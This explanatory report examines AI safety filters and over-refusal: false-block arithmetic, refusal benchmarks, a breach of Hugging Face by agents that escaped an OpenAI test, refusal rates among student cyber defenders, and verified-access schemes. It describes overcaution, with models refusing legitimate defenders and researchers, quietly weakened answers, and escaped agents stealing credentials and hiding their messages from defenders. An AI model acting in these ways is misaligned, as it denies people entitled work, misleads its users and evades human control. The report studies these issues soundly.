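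The result depends heavily on the share of attackers. If p is the share of malicious requests, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are mistakes is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

With c at 95% and f at 0.5%, the formula gives these results:

| Malicious requests per million | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
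|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |

Correct blocks outnumber mistaken ones only if more than about one request in 190 is malicious. Cutting the false refusal rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would lower the share of blocks that are mistakes to 34% in the middle row. If malicious requests were also ten times rarer, that share would return to 84%.

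A filter may be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistaken, because preventing one chemical attack could justify interrupting a great many homework sessions. The formula doesn't account for how bad each outcome is. The arithmetic does show, however, that a block is not good evidence against the user. In the case shown in the middle row, a company that closed accounts after a single block would mostly be closing the accounts of innocent people.

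Someone who sends 20 requests on each of 250 working days sends 5,000 a year. At a false refusal rate of 0.5%, that person would have about 25 requests wrongly blocked each year, and at 0.05%, two or three. Mistakes don't fall evenly on everyone, so some users would see more blocks than this and others fewer.

### Whether cautious models refuse more harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusals by the models themselves with requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest and OR-Bench were early collections of such requests, and Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench to set their thresholds. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether models that refuse harmful requests more often also refuse harmless ones more often.

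*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on OR-Bench and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. A strict trade-off would give a figure near −1. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests, so its users faced many mistaken refusals and were still poorly protected. Another model refused to build a website because it would feature "debatable content".

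*SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite using newly generated questions. With few exceptions, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless borderline questions (rank correlation 0.84). The benchmark's false refusal scores hardly matched those from XSTest, which suggests that "false refusal" covers several different failings and that the choice of questions affects the result.

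*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. Across all 72, there was no significant relation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. But within the Claude and Gemini families, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions strongly tended to refuse more harmless ones, with rank correlations of −0.89 for Claude and −0.82 for Gemini, though each family had only seven models.

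Models from different developers vary in how well they recognise danger and in how cautious they are. A model that recognises danger poorly can both miss attacks and refuse harmless requests, and enough such models will hide a trade-off in the overall figures. Models from one family are more alike in skill, so differences in caution show up more clearly. This does not explain the *SSP-Bench* result, which also came from models by several developers. But it fits how a single filter works, since lowering its threshold can only catch more attacks by also blocking more harmless requests.

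*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology research prompts at several levels of danger and concluded that a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety. A better sign is whether the model refuses more often as requests become more dangerous. A simple count of refusals also misses the partial answers that nine of the models gave to requests with both peaceful and harmful uses. It is still unclear whether those answers would help an attacker. Researchers have a limited understanding of why models refuse harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies do little to explain why this happens even when every label in a model's safety training was correct.

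### Who bears the mistakes

A filter that wrongly blocks few questions on average can still wrongly block many in a particular subject. Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from the public chatbot logs, the main model refused 3.6% by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. Chemists who ask advanced questions are probably blocked most often.

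Trained refusals also block harmless questions on some topics more than others. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. People who study or teach about prejudice seem likely to encounter such refusals often, though this is an inference because the benchmark has no data on who asks each question.

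Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a more extreme example. Its filters blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Blocked requests went to an older, less capable Claude model, so most users still got an answer, but a weaker one. An informal test on the website seconds0 soon afterwards used 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology and none in computer security. The older model answered every question. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, but it is odd that a filter aimed at biological weapons blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology.

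Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that such blocks were partly deliberate. The company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only harmless material. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The same announcement describes how the response to one jailbreak affected users who had no part in it. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says several less capable models could find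 the same software flaws, so the method gave attackers no special advantage. If that is right, programmers face more interruptions for a small gain in security, although the new filter also helped to bring the model back.

Users can trigger a filter with words they did not write. Anthropic's help page for Claude Opus 5 says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A nurse who uploads a long hospital document may be blocked because of one paragraph in it, and may find it hard to work out which.

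A filter's mistakes are easier to correct if users know about them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 openly redirected biology and cybersecurity requests, but quietly weakened its answers when it detected work on developing advanced AI. AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours of the launch. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question or using another product.

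Filters can also hinder the people who check whether a model is safe. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker model. As a result, the public had less outside evidence about the model that needed the strongest safeguards.

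### What better filters can and cannot fix

Evidence since 2025 suggests that much of the trade-off is temporary. Anthropic's filters went from refusing 44% of traffic to 0.05%, and the newer design resisted human attackers better than the older one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks. They concluded that the 26% error rate on graduate-level chemistry was mainly due to the filter's limited ability in chemistry. Training on the list of permitted topics also improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%, because a filter that identifies harmless requests more accurately can use a stricter threshold for the rest.

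Biology filters have improved similarly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a rewritten constitution cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. The tests found no increase in the risk of biological weapons, because the old filter had been blocking plainly harmless questions.

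The update changed little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate requests in these fields are often hard to distinguish from dangerous ones, because a weapons maker could ask some of the same questions in the same words. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

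Suppose 1,000 people send an identical question about growing a virus, and 999 of them work on vaccines while one is an attacker. A filter that receives only the question has to treat them all alike, so it must either refuse the 999 researchers or answer the attacker. Interpreting the text more accurately would not change this. The impossibility theorem of Mattsson and colleagues rests on a similar assumption.

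So far, the developer makes the remaining judgement about harm. Anthropic chose to block because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the filters improved. Blocking gave people in other fields a better model sooner, while biologists had to wait. Whether that was right depends on how likely an attack was and how much medical research the delay held up. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for either.

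Knowing that a user is honest would not settle every case either. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate conditions and require an answer to meet both. If an honest user asks which race of people to avoid, no answer can do so, since the answer the user wants would be discriminatory. Villa and colleagues have the system put harmlessness first, even though this leaves the user dissatisfied. They add that without regulatory oversight, the developer or provider decides what counts as harmless.

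For questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses, a developer can limit the harm to wrongly flagged users by having a weaker model answer rather than refusing, as Anthropic does. It can also look for evidence outside the text. Anthropic is starting to consider signs that an account is trustworthy, and it offers looser safeguards to life scientists it has verified. Such evidence helps people who have a record or an employer to vouch for them, but not a student with a new account who asks an unusual question about toxins.

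## The Hugging Face investigation, where safeguards refused the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out long tasks. These agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI, though Hugging Face did not know that yet. When its staff asked commercial models to help examine the evidence, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. A company in the middle of a break-in has less time to wait or rephrase a request than a student whose question triggers a filter. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

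### What the investigators had to analyse

The agents got in through the software that processes the datasets users upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset made one of the company's machines run the intruder's code. The agents took control of that machine and collected credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity). Over a weekend they moved through several internal groups of servers and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or applications.

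The company's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of a later, longer report, gives a total of roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on a single day. Much of the material was misleading. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a log full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer.

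Hugging Face's staff had to work out the order of events, which credentials the agents had touched, and which actions had done real damage. They also needed traces, such as file names and addresses, that would show whether a machine had been affected. They used language models to analyze the whole log, and they estimate that this took hours instead of days.

The agents had also disguised their messages by splitting each one into pieces, compressing it and scrambling it with a key. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff found after reproducing the key. A company cannot revoke a stolen password if it does not know about the theft, but Hugging Face partly protected itself against thefts it had missed by also replacing credentials as a precaution.

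### Why evidence looks like an attack

The staff began with leading commercial models, using an API to send text to the models on the providers' servers. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channel that carried instructions to the agents. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out.

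As with the question about growing a virus, an honest user and an attacker can send the same words. An investigator who finds a malicious program on a company server may ask what each part does, and the program's author may ask the same question if it doesn't work. Careful wording doesn't help the investigator much, because the filter also checks the attached log.

The volume of evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose each log entry has a 1% chance of triggering a filter, independently of the others, and an investigator submits 100 entries at a time. A batch gets through only if no entry triggers the filter, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the filter would block almost two batches in three. In a log of an actual attack, far more than 1% of entries are likely to look suspicious.

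Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released the month before. Because the model's weights are public, Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filter. noze reports that the team used a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. With it they worked out the agents' scrambling scheme, decoded the hidden programs and built a tool for browsing the log. Open-weight models may still be trained to refuse some requests. Hugging Face does not mention any refusals by GLM-5.2, but it gives no count of refusals for any model, so its account cannot show how much refusal rates differed.

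Running GLM-5.2 locally was also more secure because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials referenced in the logs did not leave Hugging Face's systems. Some of those credentials might still have worked, and sending them to an API would have put them on another company's servers, where a second breach or a careless employee could have exposed them. Hugging Face also did not know at the time whose model had attacked it, so it could not have been sure that the API provider had no part in the incident.

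### Whether the Chinese model stopped the attack

Several news outlets gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face's disclosure did. The *South China Morning Post* published an opinion article by Wei (2026) titled *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. In TechRadar's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, Udinmwen (2026) credited the model with containing the OpenAI agent. A CNA report said Hugging Face used the model to "rein in" the agent.

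The disclosure describes containment, the work of cutting off the intruder's access, separately from the analysis of what the intruder did. Hugging Face's staff closed the two weaknesses through which the dataset had run code, removed the agents from the affected servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the log analysis.

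The order of events also counts against the claim. According to noze, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The team retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside server they had used as a base, while it was trying to stop the intrusion, according to a passage from Hugging Face's later report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The team had therefore started trying to stop the attack before it had those logs to analyse.

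However, Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* repeats a CNBC interview in which Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that the team had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and had been able "to contain it very quickly using this model". The two accounts are compatible if containment includes the clean-up. Staff could use a list of the credentials the agents had touched to see which ones to revoke, and the model probably sped up that work. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked for help on 20 July with the credentials it had found in its own investigation, Hugging Face had already revoked them. None of this shows that GLM-5.2 cut off the agents' access.

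It is also wrong to say that GLM-5.2 detected the attack, as Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported in Fortune. Hugging Face's monitoring system first flagged the intrusion, using a language model that sorts security alerts and that the company did not name. This system was only partly successful. According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but nothing raised the priority of those signs or combined them into one picture during the attack.

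### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

Hugging Face's experience is a single case without refusal counts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests that students had sent to language models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake.

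The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates also varied with the kind of request:

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| System hardening (closing openings before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
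| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The zero for log analysis, which seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience, is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the requests. They checked each request for keywords in a fixed order, starting with malware and ending with log analysis, and put it in the first category that matched. A request to find malware in a log therefore counted as malware analysis, and only requests that matched no earlier category counted as log analysis. Hugging Face's log was full of malicious code, so the 34.3% for malware analysis is the closer comparison.

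#### How much attack vocabulary explains

The models refused requests containing attack vocabulary, meaning any of 11 words on the researchers' list, 2.72 times as often as other requests. Judging by the percentages, only about one request in 20 contained any of these words, so about seven in eight refusals were of requests with none of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the requests themselves were different. A question containing "exploit" may be more dangerous than one about a firewall for reasons other than the word itself.

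Campbell and colleagues tested whether vocabulary explained the refusals by training simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each program on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. This suggests that the models reacted to how similar a request's meaning was to that of a harmful one, and that a list of banned words would not explain most of the refusals. Defenders have to discuss attacks, so milder wording can solve only part of the problem.

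#### Why saying "I am authorised" may backfire

When students said they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorised exercise, the models refused almost twice as often. To test whether the claim caused the refusals, the researchers had these requests rewritten without it and resubmitted them. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the vocabulary comparison because the technical task stayed the same. The models refused half of the requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

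Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The claim of authorisation may signal to a model that the request is sensitive, or it may resemble a jailbreak, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. If the second explanation is right, suspicion is not necessarily irrational. About one student request in 20 contained such a claim. If one attacker's request in five did, a claim would multiply the odds that a request came from an attacker by four. The study cannot show whether attackers really make such claims more often, because it contains no attackers. Without them, a model that helped everyone with everything would have scored perfectly, so the study also cannot show which of the three models struck the best balance.

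#### Limits of the figures

The reported refusal rates are probably overestimates, and Campbell and colleagues call them upper bounds. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", so it would count a helpful answer about how to isolate a potentially malicious file as a refusal. This could particularly inflate the figure for malware analysis. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they classified 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. Those 200 answers evidently included far more refusals than the full collection, so the overall rates can't be corrected by simply applying the same difference.

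The paper's 12.2% includes both outright refusals and vague, unusable answers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for a general audience, describes the figure as outright refusals alone and says that counting vague answers would raise it.

The requests were also single messages from students, and a professional might have rephrased a refused question or added context. The study did not measure how much time the students lost or whether the refusals affected their defence. The three models date from 2024. Newer models may recognise defensive work better, but they are also much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so providers have put stricter filters around them.

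Rephrasing is harder for a defensive agent that works without supervision. Campbell and colleagues did not test any agents, but they warn that such an agent might have a request refused, leave a system exposed and still report that it had finished.

### The argument about asymmetry

In response to the incident, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He told Forlini that attackers ignore safeguards, and that during an attack a company cannot rely on tools that flag its account or refuse to examine malicious code. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue's business is built around open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack.

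Lukasz Olejnik, an independent consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, similarly told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage if capable models remain available to attackers while safety rules restrict legitimate defenders. He expects that disadvantage to grow as open-weight models improve. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the case to argue that limits on American models only make the United States less competitive.

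The argument assumes that attackers can get a capable model that will help them and defenders cannot. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for either assumption. The attacker was an OpenAI agent in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out, so the incident does not show what a criminal can do with a model that anyone can download. The defenders did find a model that would help them, and an attacker could have downloaded the same one.

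Hugging Face's disadvantage was the time it spent on models that refused, though it has not said how much time that was. Bianco, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, writes in *The safety penalty* (2026) that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face says only that its analysis as a whole was faster than usual, which does not rule out a delay at the start.

For most organisations, switching would be harder. Bianco notes that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, while few security teams have the computers and expertise to run one at short notice. Campbell and colleagues add that an attacker can choose a model with no safeguards or remove them by fine-tuning, while a company's own rules may limit its security staff to commercial models. This version of the argument requires only that defenders are less free than attackers to use open-weight models.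 It is plausible, but neither Bianco nor Campbell and colleagues measured how many companies are in this position. Bianco's employer also sells incident response services, so his article gives a vendor's view.

How much safeguards hinder attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. Bianco believes that most of the gap in reasoning has closed. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both released more capable models by the time of the attack. If open-weight models catch up some months later, safeguards on the newest commercial models deny attackers their new abilities for those months. Companies can use that time to find and fix flaws in their software, but only if the safeguards let them use the models to do so.

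The main objection to removing safeguards is that attackers also pose as defenders. CNA reported that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into helping by presenting their work as defensive. Without safeguards, attackers would not need to trick the models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that safeguards on American models were creating an opening for competitors but that removing them was not the answer. He recommended that providers control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone.

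Hugging Face's disclosure is closer to Kothari's position than to its own chief executive's. The company wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an incident.

Campbell also wants to keep safeguards but proposes that the model receive authorisation as a signal from the surrounding system rather than from the user's prompt. This would address both the suspicion that honest claims of authorisation arouse and the ease of typing false ones. Someone would have to check the user beforehand. On 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for security professionals.

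SANS concludes from this kind of delay that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The fallback needs testing on realistic material, because a model that answers every question in a training exercise may still refuse actual malware. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns security teams not to assume that their tools will work on the code and files that real attackers leave behind.

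Refusals can also interrupt work that might prevent an attack. *open models open harnesses open security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a security review of the team's own software. Claude Fable 5 refused to carry it out. GPT-5.6 Sol did a decent job of listing ways someone might attack the software, then refused to go beyond a certain point. The team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, using an open-source agent tool that the letter also promotes.

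A similar case occurred during an actual attack in October 2026. Intruders broke into a service run by OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, and may have obtained customers' keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reported that the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users. Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's creators, said that leading AI models helped with the investigation at first but then began to refuse. *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, relayed an Axios report that the refusals started when the team reached code that might be malicious. The evidence for the refusals is Raad's own account, and the report does not identify the models. OpenCode then obtained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less restricted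 models.

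## Verified access to less restricted models for security professionals

Some AI companies run programmes that loosen a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Daybreak Blue, which OpenCode joined, is one of these, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for security professionals. The checks give the company evidence about who sent a request, which a filter cannot get from the text. But they take time, and some honest applicants lack the required documents.

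### How OpenAI divides its users

OpenAI started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At first OpenAI reduced refusals for individuals who passed an automated identity check, and it worked with a few organisations on more permissive models. By August many defenders were running into high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month OpenAI introduced two levels of access, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

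Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission, and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Red members can also use models that OpenAI trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, adults with an eligible paid plan can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individuals go through an identity check that includes a government ID. They also need a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee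 approval.

Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Approval takes effect only once someone switches Daybreak on for the account or project. Individual members who had not set up a security key by 1 October 2026 were to lose their access and return to the standard safeguards. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak describes no other procedure for removing a member.

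Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from OpenAI's strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as having "critical" hacking abilities, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. Only Red members get fewer refusals from these two models, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. An incident responder with Blue access therefore has to choose between a stronger model with full safeguards and a weaker one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members.

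### How Anthropic divides its users

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic at first chose the members itself. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to Glasswing partners. When Fable's filters detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch for any restricted subject, including cybersecurity. That average includes people who never ask about security, so the rate for a security team could be far higher.

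Fable 5.1 came out less than three months later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that anyone may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

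In October Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The program now has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out. They compare with OpenAI's as follows:

| Level | Who may apply | Main work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, patch validation |
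| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, validation of vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

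An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of experience in security testing. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

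Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The biology filters also stay on. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may also remove a member who uses this access to serve customers without separate approval. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses this access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

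### One request at different levels of access

OpenAI has published its models' responses to the same request at different levels of access. The request was for a program that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and encryption keys, and decrypts the Chrome browser's saved cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. A penetration tester might use such a program to show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could also use it.

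GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request whether the user had ordinary or Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for Red members, also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method. Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but does not change the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to reduce those refusals.

OpenAI then measured how often its models completed advanced requests of this kind, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits:

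| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers offensive techniques that Blue is not meant to unlock, so Blue's poor result does not show that it is of little use. OpenAI gave no matching figures for malware analysis or incident response, the work Hugging Face needed help with. The comparison also relies on OpenAI's own test.

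An unverified defender who asks Anthropic's models to analyze malware may have the request interrupted. Defense Access permits this work, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter some refusals.

A more permissive model is not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but Sol did best on a harder version in its standard setting. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Much of the benefit to Red members therefore comes from fewer refusals.

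Verified access can still be valuable. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined. The researchers reported both to Google, which issued a fix. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to do work that its predecessors had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its announcement, so it shows what the model can do at its best.

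### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only the lower level of either scheme through the normal application process. That level allows a bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards for reporting flaws, to confirm that a vulnerability is real. Developing exploits requires a higher level, which is for organisations, so even an independent researcher with more experience than a company's staff can't normally get access for that work.

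Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but they may have to supply more paperwork than well-known ones. A firm with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability needs no other proof. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also show public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference. These rules make it harder for criminals to set up a company just to get access, but they also exclude new firms founded by competent people.

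Access has also depended on which product a customer used. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 had become nearly unusable in Cursor. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor did not yet have an application process and planned to offer one to large customers first. Anthropic's program now accepts applications through outside products if those products support it.

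Access also depends on country. When Mythos 5.1 came out alongside Fable 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an organisation might not qualify, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. OpenAI has also tightened access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* by Yubico, which sells the kind of key OpenAI now requires.

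These restrictions have a security purpose, because a government could force a local company to hand over its access. But hospitals and utilities in the affected countries also need protection from cyberattacks. They can still use a model with published weights if they have the computers and staff to run it.

The companies' descriptions of their schemes do not give the number of applications, approvals or rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest applicants fail. There is little evidence on individual cases. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. The newsletter suggested that published work, conference talks and ties to a known organisation helped early applicants, which would mean the system works fastest for people who already have a reputation.

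### Slow approvals and stolen accounts

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days after approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

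Two days is quick for an administrative review, but an attack can be over in less than five, as the intrusion at Hugging Face was. An organisation that applied on discovering such an intrusion could probably use the model for the later investigation, but might get it too late to help stop the intruder. Security teams therefore have to apply before they need access.

Many smaller companies have no security team and hire an outside firm when something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm's initial approval covers only its own systems, and it needs a second approval to work for clients, which takes about a week. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to companies' internal use and directs those with outside customers to a separate partner programme. A small company's access to less restricted models during an attack may therefore depend on whether the firm it hires already has approval for client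 work.

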